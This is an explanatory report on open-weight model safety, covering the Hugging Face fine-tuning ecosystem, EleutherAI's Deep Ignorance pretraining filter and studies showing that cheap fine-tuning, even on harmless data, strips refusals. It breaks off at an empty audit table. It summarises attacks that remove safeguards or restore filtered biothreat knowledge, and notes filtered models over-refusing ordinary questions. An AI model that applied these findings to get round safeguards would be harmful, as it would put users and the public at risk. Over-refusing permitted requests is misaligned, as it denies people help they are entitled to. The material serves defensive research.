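# Safety research and tools from open-source AI communities, and how far they reach the people who fine-tune models

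## Who releases open models, who fine-tunes them, and who works on their safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and publish the result. The organisation that released the model cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Safety therefore also depends on what many other people train the model on, whether they test it afterwards, and whether they put any safeguards between it and its users.

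Several groups publish free tools for these tasks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that began as a volunteer chat group, works on training data, on tests and on software for examining a model's internals. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a safety classifier (a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed under a policy).

Most sharing of open models happens on Hugging Face, a hub where people publish models, datasets and small applications. Its index, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia, a prolific publisher of open models, agreed to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the number of users at more than 18 million and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and make of hardware.

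### From a release to a laptop

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 illustrates what happens to a model after its release. Before release, it went through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then usually train the base model on instructions paired with good responses to make an instruct model. Safety training, which makes a model decline or handle harmful requests, also mostly happens at this stage.

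Anyone who has a released model can fine-tune it, which means training it further, normally on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and uses IBM's Granite as an example. IBM's release had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but the family grew to 146 derivatives across five generations. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation gets one that several other people have altered since IBM released the original.

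Training every parameter of a large model takes expensive hardware, so many fine-tuners instead train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the unchanged model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps a large matrix W from the original model fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of BA is 16, the fine-tuner trains about 131,000 numbers rather than 16.8 million.

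*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs on the hub in the hundreds of thousands. Their quality is uneven. The researchers collected LoRAs for one popular model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and excluded those without licence information. Some of the rest did not fit the base model their uploaders had stated, and some had invalid numbers in their weights. The final collection contained 958 LoRAs.

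Merging combines the parameters of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no further training. The aim is a model that keeps the skills of each. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

The last step before a model runs on a laptop is compression, mostly by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a version of a model that size with roughly one bit per parameter, which takes up 3.9 gigabytes and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. A person who runs Granite at home probably uses a compressed file that someone outside IBM made, perhaps from a version that another person fine-tuned.

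### Open-weight and fully open models

A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as downloadable weights, so outsiders can see what the model learned from and repeat the training. EleutherAI, for example, released its Pythia models with snapshots taken during training and the order in which the models saw the data. Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplies the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

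Models with available training data drew 79.3% of downloads from the Hugging Face hub up to 2022 but just under 40% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had access to the hub's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 because several of them work at Hugging Face, and they had annotators label 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand. Part of this decline reflects a shift in downloads from small models that classify text or images to large ones that generate them. A fine-tuner who starts from a typical open-weight model today has to rely on the developer's account of its training data.

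### The populations and their sizes

The download history is also the best guide to whose models people use. Raw counts are misleading because automated software downloads some old models repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which still accounted for 97.6% of downloads. The table shows their breakdown of downloads by type of publisher, in percent; the last column runs to August 2025.

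| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Upstream developers, the organisations that train and release the original models, are mostly in the first row, which also includes companies that only adapt other people's models. A handful of these developers supply the models that most of the others build on. Fortune (2026) reported that the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba, chiefly its Qwen family, had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

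The number of people who fine-tune models is much harder to establish. The hub's 18 million users include people who have only ever downloaded something, and many of the more than 200,000 companies that Huang counts there run models without changing them. Derivatives are easier to count, but those counts also differ. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day through July. On 1 December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported over 170,000 (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026), which fits that growth rate. Alibaba told Fortune there were more than 300,000. Some of the gap may exist because many uploaders never state which model they started from.

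Most of these models are rarely downloaded. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report put the share of models below 200 downloads at only about half, so the two reports must count differently, but downloads are extremely concentrated on either count. This complicates any claim about how far a safety practice has spread, because a practice adopted by every publisher in the top 1.5% would cover nearly all downloads but miss almost all fine-tuners.

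A group that barely existed a few years ago now stands between the fine-tuners and the users. Its members compress, convert and repost other people's models. Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent downloads to just three such accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community. The copies often get more downloads than the originals. *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes a set of merged models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the official files by April 2026 and about 63,600 of compressed versions by third parties. In the hub's October list of trending models, one compressed copy of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1.38 million downloads, while the original had 117,000. Some derivatives on the list are also advertised as behaving differently, including a Qwen derivative with "Uncensored" in its name that had 1.73 million downloads.

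Application builders put a model behind an interface that other people use. The hub hosts demonstrations and small applications as "Spaces", and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counted more than a million of them and 2.56 million model repositories. Only a small fraction of models were linked to any Space, and the top tenth of linked models accounted for 79.8% of the links. These figures cover only public applications on one site and miss companies that build models into their own products, so the true number of builders is unknown and surely larger.

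According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the hub in September 2026.

Universities and non-profits together account for about 15% of downloads, and only some of them work on safety.

### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group chat on Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had presented earlier that year without releasing its weights. The volunteers published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020, then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. EleutherAI says GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. The group incorporated as a non-profit research institute in early 2023.

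Safety became a focus of EleutherAI only after its founding, according to its blog post about its history. At first, members worked on other things and had a single Discord channel for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. More channels and reading groups followed, and alignment eventually became the central concern of much of the leadership. All the founders left to work on it full time, at OpenAI and at a new company called Conjecture. Those who stayed decided to pursue new projects only if they believed the projects would not, on balance, increase existential risk from AI.

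Not everyone in AI safety found the change convincing. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, turned down an application for EleutherAI because it saw the work as mostly capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. It was willing to consider alignment research by some of the same people. The doubt was reasonable, because the group's best-known early releases were large models and the data to train them, which are as useful to someone building a product as to someone studying how models fail. EleutherAI argues that independent researchers cannot study the safety of large models unless they can obtain one, and that the employees of a few companies should not decide alone what becomes of the technology. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, later recommended $2.6 million over three years for the institute's interpretability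 research, the study of what happens inside a model.

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It divides its safety research into three areas. In open-weight safety, researchers look for safeguards that still work when anyone can inspect and retrain the model. One project in this area, Deep Ignorance, filters dangerous knowledge out of training data. In behavioural safety, they study when a model's answer reflects information stored in the model and when it reflects what training rewarded. The third area is privacy and security, including the extraction of memorised training data.

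EleutherAI still runs mainly through its public Discord server. Anyone can read along, but the discussion is for researchers, and EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research mostly to observe. That rule is sensible for a research group with 15 staff, but it means the server does not offer a help desk for hobbyists whose first fine-tune fails.

### Community, company and joint safety work

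Open-source communities made only some of the safety tools that are free to download. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a program that runs models through standard tests, came out of such a community, while Meta's employees built Llama Guard, which is open because Meta published the weights. EleutherAI also works with other organizations. It founded the EvalEval Coalition, which works on how to evaluate AI, with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. It runs an accelerator for safety in pretraining with the research non-profit FAR.AI, and it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on Deep Ignorance.

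The first reason it matters who makes a safety tool is maintenance. Tools need updating because new models require new adjustments and people find ways around old filters. A company can pay staff to keep a tool up to date, but it can also drop the tool when its priorities change, and outsiders who have only the weights cannot easily rebuild it on new data. Anyone can repair community software, but whether someone does depends on volunteers and grants. Contributors may also leave, as EleutherAI's founders did within a few years. A joint project can draw on more institutions, but maintaining it may be nobody's main job once the shared funding ends.

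A company that publishes both a model and the classifier meant to guard it has written the policy, chosen the training examples and often run the first tests. The classifier may be excellent, but fine-tuners whose users or laws differ from those the company had in mind need independent evidence before they can trust it. Community work is easier to inspect when the data and code are public, but that helps only if someone competent inspects it. The Long-Term Future Fund's refusal also shows that openness alone did not settle the purpose of EleutherAI's work. Joint authorship can help because partners with different interests check one another, but it can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

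All of this work comes from people who chose to think about safety. The company team that adapts Qwen for customer service, the hobbyist who trains an adapter over a weekend and the volunteer who compresses forty models a month did not make that choice, yet together they shape much of what ends up on users' machines. They may inherit or remove a safeguard without knowing it. Does open safety work reach them?

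## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a developer removes dangerous material from the data before pretraining, the model never learns it, and every model derived from that one starts with the same gap in its knowledge. The safeguard therefore reaches fine-tuners who have never heard of it. How much it protects depends on how large the gap is and how easily someone can fill it.

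### Why safeguards added later come off

Safety training comes after pretraining, and it mostly changes how a model responds to requests while leaving the knowledge in its parameters. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities.

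A more ambitious approach, unlearning, tries to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains adapters that scramble the model's internal activity only when it processes harmful text. These methods also tend to fail within several hundred steps of further training, where each step updates the parameters once on a small batch of text. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo them. Anyone running the model can also switch off a separate filter on its inputs or outputs, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

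Tamper resistance is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it stops working. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the protected model on the forbidden material, testing it at intervals and recording how many steps, tokens or dollars it needs to match an otherwise identical model that never had the safeguard. A more skilled attacker might need less, so the result is an upper limit on the protection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post distinguishes resistance from robustness. The institute does not expect any filter to withstand unlimited training on good data, and hopes only to stop people who have little such data.

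### How Deep Ignorance filters a training set

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. They avoided real weapons information and instead used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover subjects such as the genetic modification of viruses, which a bioweapons developer would need to understand but which are fairly harmless in themselves. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain this proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

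The first stage of the filter searches documents for keywords. To build the list, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then checked in a second pass that each term pointed to biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program looks for these terms in every training document and passes any document that contains fewer than two. This cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training set and left 8.42% for closer inspection.

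On documents with known labels, the list caught 98% of those it was meant to catch, but they made up only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set. The list includes words such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in plenty of harmless text.

Flagged documents therefore go to a second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model that analyses text rather than generating it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Dangerous knowledge on the web doesn't always look like a journal article, so they included versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold.

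### Why two stages are cheap

Researchers express the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps. In this project, training took about 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token. One model with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens therefore cost

8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute used for training. About two-thirds of that went to having Llama write and label example documents, which a developer needs to do only once. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a quarter of one percent of the training compute.

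Without the keyword stage, the classifier would have had to read about twelve times as many documents. If those were of similar length, its share of the compute would have risen to nearly 3%. Using a large model to read every document would have been impractical. Reading takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so Llama 3.3 70B would have needed 2 × 70 billion × 550 billion, or 7.7 × 10²² FLOPs, to read the training set once. That is about two and a half times the compute used to train the model on it.

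The FLOP count understates the computing resources that filtering needs, because it leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and any time the GPUs sit idle. The filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs. If the whole cluster was reserved for it, it used 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. For a developer who rents machines by the hour, filtering might cost closer to a fifth of a training run than a hundredth, although the developer can then train several models on the filtered data.

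### What the filtered models did not learn

All the models had the same 6.9-billion-parameter design. The researchers trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material, in a final phase called annealing. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used both filtering stages in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models also reached 550 billion tokens. Nothing else differed, so they could attribute differences in the results to the filter.

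A model can beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the four options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one separately. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

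| Model | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filters lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing on the cloze version, but only about halfway there on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage over guessing may be test-taking skill, because a model can often narrow down four visible options without knowing the subject.

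Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so the average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. EleutherAI was surprised that deleting nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That may be right, but these models were fairly weak. The unfiltered one scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, against 65% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is of similar size. A commercial developer would want to see the same result on a stronger model.

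### How much further training the gap withstands

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the proxy papers in two passes, totaling about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. This favored the attacker, since the test questions came from the same body of papers. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after a small part of the training. The filtered models also improved but were still behind the unfiltered model at the end. Among ten earlier studies of this kind that O'Brien and colleagues compared, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps and most were far shorter.

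The researchers also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to simulate fine-tuning by someone with no interest in biology. Circuit breaking failed again, even though the new data had nothing to do with biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one full attack at about $50 in rented computing. If anything stops an attacker, it has to be the difficulty of getting the data. WMDP, a harmless proxy for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the real material should be harder to assemble. This argument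 is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well fine-tuning works on a dataset made with less effort.

Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution, although that data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering had more effect on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins by 0.124 and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

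However, the missing sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. At the sizes tested so far, filtering protects only against people who cannot get the missing data.

### Where filtering does not help

Filtering a topic out of the training data does not stop a model from using information on that topic when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of the proxy papers, then gave them to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Any application that lets a model search the web or a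 document store can supply such text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. This limits the harm but does not remove it, since a model may explain material that its user could not follow.

Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking cover different weaknesses. Combining them also made the models harder to attack with example questions in the prompt. But every combination failed when the attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts. The team also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. On some tests the false documents raised the scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biological language.

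Filtering is also much less useful against toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. They argue that a virology protocol consists of precise facts found in a few documents, while rudeness or compliance is a way of responding that a model can pick up from almost anything. This explanation fits the results so far, though the evidence on toxicity comes from small models.

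Many dangerous subjects probably fall between these two cases. Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity as an open problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also warn that developers may discover a filter's mistakes only at the end of a long training run, when fixing them means starting again. The web text in Deep Ignorance was in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained on the same facts in other languages.

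### Halving the data, removing single words and training against the subject

The most discouraging result comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter, which are hard to compare because developers often do not publish how much they removed.

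The comparison is a weak test of Deep Ignorance's method because a model can learn a fact from the half of the data that remains, and gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. It is still a useful warning that a developer can truthfully report reducing hazardous data and yet release a model with no measurable gap in hazardous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because one document may contain both dangerous and useful text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their more effective variant replaces each medical token with a placeholder and never trains the model to predict what was there. To identify medical tokens, they labelled a sample with the help of an interpretability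 tool and trained a small classifier on the labels.

They expressed the effect as lost computing power. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than these.

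The study also found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, contrary to a common objection. After some refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions normally. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a developer who filters whole documents and then adds safety training may end up with a model that annoys its users.

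*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the documents that filtering would remove. Once every 50 training steps, it takes a step that increases the model's error in predicting medical documents, whereas ordinary training reduces prediction error. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. General ability suffered little, but the model became worse at biology, the most closely related subject.

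In DETER, a filtered model lost its resistance after 100,000 tokens of further training, whereas the filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted 300 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study decides that a model has recovered the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can make quick progress towards that by picking up the style and vocabulary of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer specific factual questions. The models also differ in size, and the filtered subjects differ in breadth. As EleutherAI notes, the field has no standard test of tamper resistance, so one study's token count cannot serve as a benchmark for another's.

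### Who can filter, and who inherits the result

Only an organisation that pretrains a model can keep dangerous knowledge out of it this way. Each Deep Ignorance model took about five days to train on 128 H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. That is cheap for a technology company but far more than a hobbyist or a small firm adapting a model for customer service could afford. Fine-tuners cannot achieve the same effect by filtering their own data, because the model they start from has already done most of its learning.

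People who fine-tune a model don't need to filter dangerous knowledge out of its pretraining data if the upstream developer has already done so. If IBM had left a subject out of Granite's pretraining, all 146 derivatives would have started without it, whatever their makers knew or cared about safety. Most safety tools depend on each person who builds on a model deciding to install something, run a test or keep a filter switched on. With pretraining data, a few dozen developers could make the decision for nearly everyone. The WikiText experiment suggests that the gap in the model's knowledge would survive a good deal of ordinary fine-tuning, which can't be said of refusals.

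A model fine-tuned from a filtered one may not keep all of the filter's protection. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the original gap on one set of tests and 33% on another. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered language model on a neighbouring field such as immunology might likewise unintentionally restore some of the knowledge the developer removed. Merging a filtered model with an unfiltered one could have the same effect.

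Filtering also hinders people with good reasons to want the removed knowledge. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes a filtered model starts from a worse position because of a decision it did not make. The laboratory can at least do what an attacker would do and put the relevant papers in the prompt, since a filtered model can still use information supplied there.

It is hard to establish how many people already fine-tune models whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but advises developers to combine it with others. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in production models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mention filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether it had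 worked. EleutherAI attributes this silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. It published its own models and filtering code so that other developers can copy the method, and withheld only the documents it had filtered out. However, its models were made for research and are too weak to attract many fine-tuners. People who build on the popular model families depend on the developer's choices about what to filter, which are rarely documented.

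## Fine-tuning a model without weakening its safety training

When people fine-tune an instruct model, they start with its refusals as well as its abilities. Those refusals can weaken even when the training data is harmless. For example, a model trained on questions about phone networks may start answering criminal requests it used to refuse. Searching the training data for harmful text would not reveal the problem, and the model may have improved at its intended task.

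### Evidence that harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer almost any harmful request. Even training on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though to a lesser extent.

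Those models are now old, but later studies have found the same effect in newer ones and with more specialised data. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained three instruct models on question-and-answer datasets about telecommunications. They tested the models on DirectHarm, a general set of harmful prompts, and used Llama Guard to label the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before training and after training on each dataset.

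| Model | Before | 80 questions | 8,000 questions | 600,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.0 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 34.5 |

The largest dataset did the most damage, but fine-tuning on 80 questions did about as much as fine-tuning on 8,000, so using a small dataset doesn't protect a model's safety training. The fine-tuning worked as intended in every case. With the largest dataset, the models' accuracy on telecom questions rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, and a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the damage.

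In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly. The model's score on an automated safety measure, where higher is safer, fell from about 5 to below 1. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a similar experiment on small Llama and Mistral models, using versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contain no safety-related questions. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

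How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it for three different tasks. The model answered 66.0% of harmful prompts after training on maths problems, 46.4% after training on code, and 6.2% after learning to classify film reviews. The researchers' safety training used only 10,000 examples, so it may have been easier to undo than a large developer's.

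*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety also changed between the developer's own training stages in OLMo 3, a fully open model family whose developer publishes intermediate snapshots.

### Why it happens

One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, which also affects other skills. If the new training data contains no harmful requests, nothing penalises the model for getting worse at refusing them. Results from Alssum and colleagues support this explanation. When they reinforced the model's safety training during the maths training, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 66.0% to under 1% with the best methods. Forgetting alone does not explain why training on film reviews damages safety so much less than training on maths problems.

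Another explanation, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Because each token depends on those before it, an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing continues much as it would have without safety training. A small change in the probabilities of the opening words can therefore change the whole answer.

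Djuhera and colleagues found this pattern in their telecom models. They measured how much each model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts differed from those of the base model, which had no safety training. The difference was large for the first few tokens and then shrank quickly. Qi and colleagues had also removed most refusals with ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the models to put obedience first.

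If this explanation is right, upstream developers could make refusals more robust by training them deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a form of safety training that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the answer. This does not mean they would resist later fine-tuning, and adding this kind of training to an existing model would be expensive for a fine-tuner.

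A further explanation is that fine-tuning does more damage when the new data resembles the data used for safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 2 on different sets of 5,000 safety examples, one similar to Alpaca and one dissimilar, and then trained both copies on Alpaca. Before the Alpaca training, both copies gave harmful answers to about 7% of test prompts. Afterwards, the copy with similar safety examples did so for 44.7% of prompts and the other for 39.7%. This difference is small compared with the overall increase in harmful answers. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar set, which similarity does not explain.

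In the same study, researchers trained a model on only 100 harmless questions from Alpaca that asked for lists. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.3% to 69.7%, while training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised it to 64.0%. The format of the data seems to matter as well as its subject. Djuhera and colleagues suspect that the lists, tables and formulas common in telecom documents had a similar effect, even though a fine-tuner checking such data would find no dangerous content.

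Wang and colleagues made a safe and an unsafe version of the model and measured how far its parameters moved towards each during ordinary fine-tuning. The parameters moved steadily towards the unsafe version. They moved fast at first, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, and then more slowly as the score collapsed. A fine-tuner who tests a model partway through training and finds it safe therefore needs to test it again at the end.

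These explanations are compatible, and all of them are probably partly right. None yet lets a fine-tuner predict from a dataset how much safety a model will lose.

### An audit of published derivatives

Laboratory experiments show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but not how often this happens in the models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that others had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. They ranked recent text-generation models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by number of fine-tunes and collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular ones. They then filtered these by quality of documentation and picked a varied set by hand. The main comparison covers eight models from the Llama 3.2 1B family and four from Qwen3 1.7B. A smaller one covers four derivatives each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B.

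The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, sorted into four axes. Five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. Another five do the same for cyberattacks. Three contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much, and two measure general knowledge and reasoning. Han and Takahashi converted every result to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. On a safety benchmark, for example, the score is

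100 × (1 − share of harmful requests the model complied with).

Each number in the table is the derivative's average score on the benchmarks within an axis, minus the official instruct model's score. A negative number means the derivative did worse, which on the over-refusal axis means it refused more harmless prompts.

| Model and purpose | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
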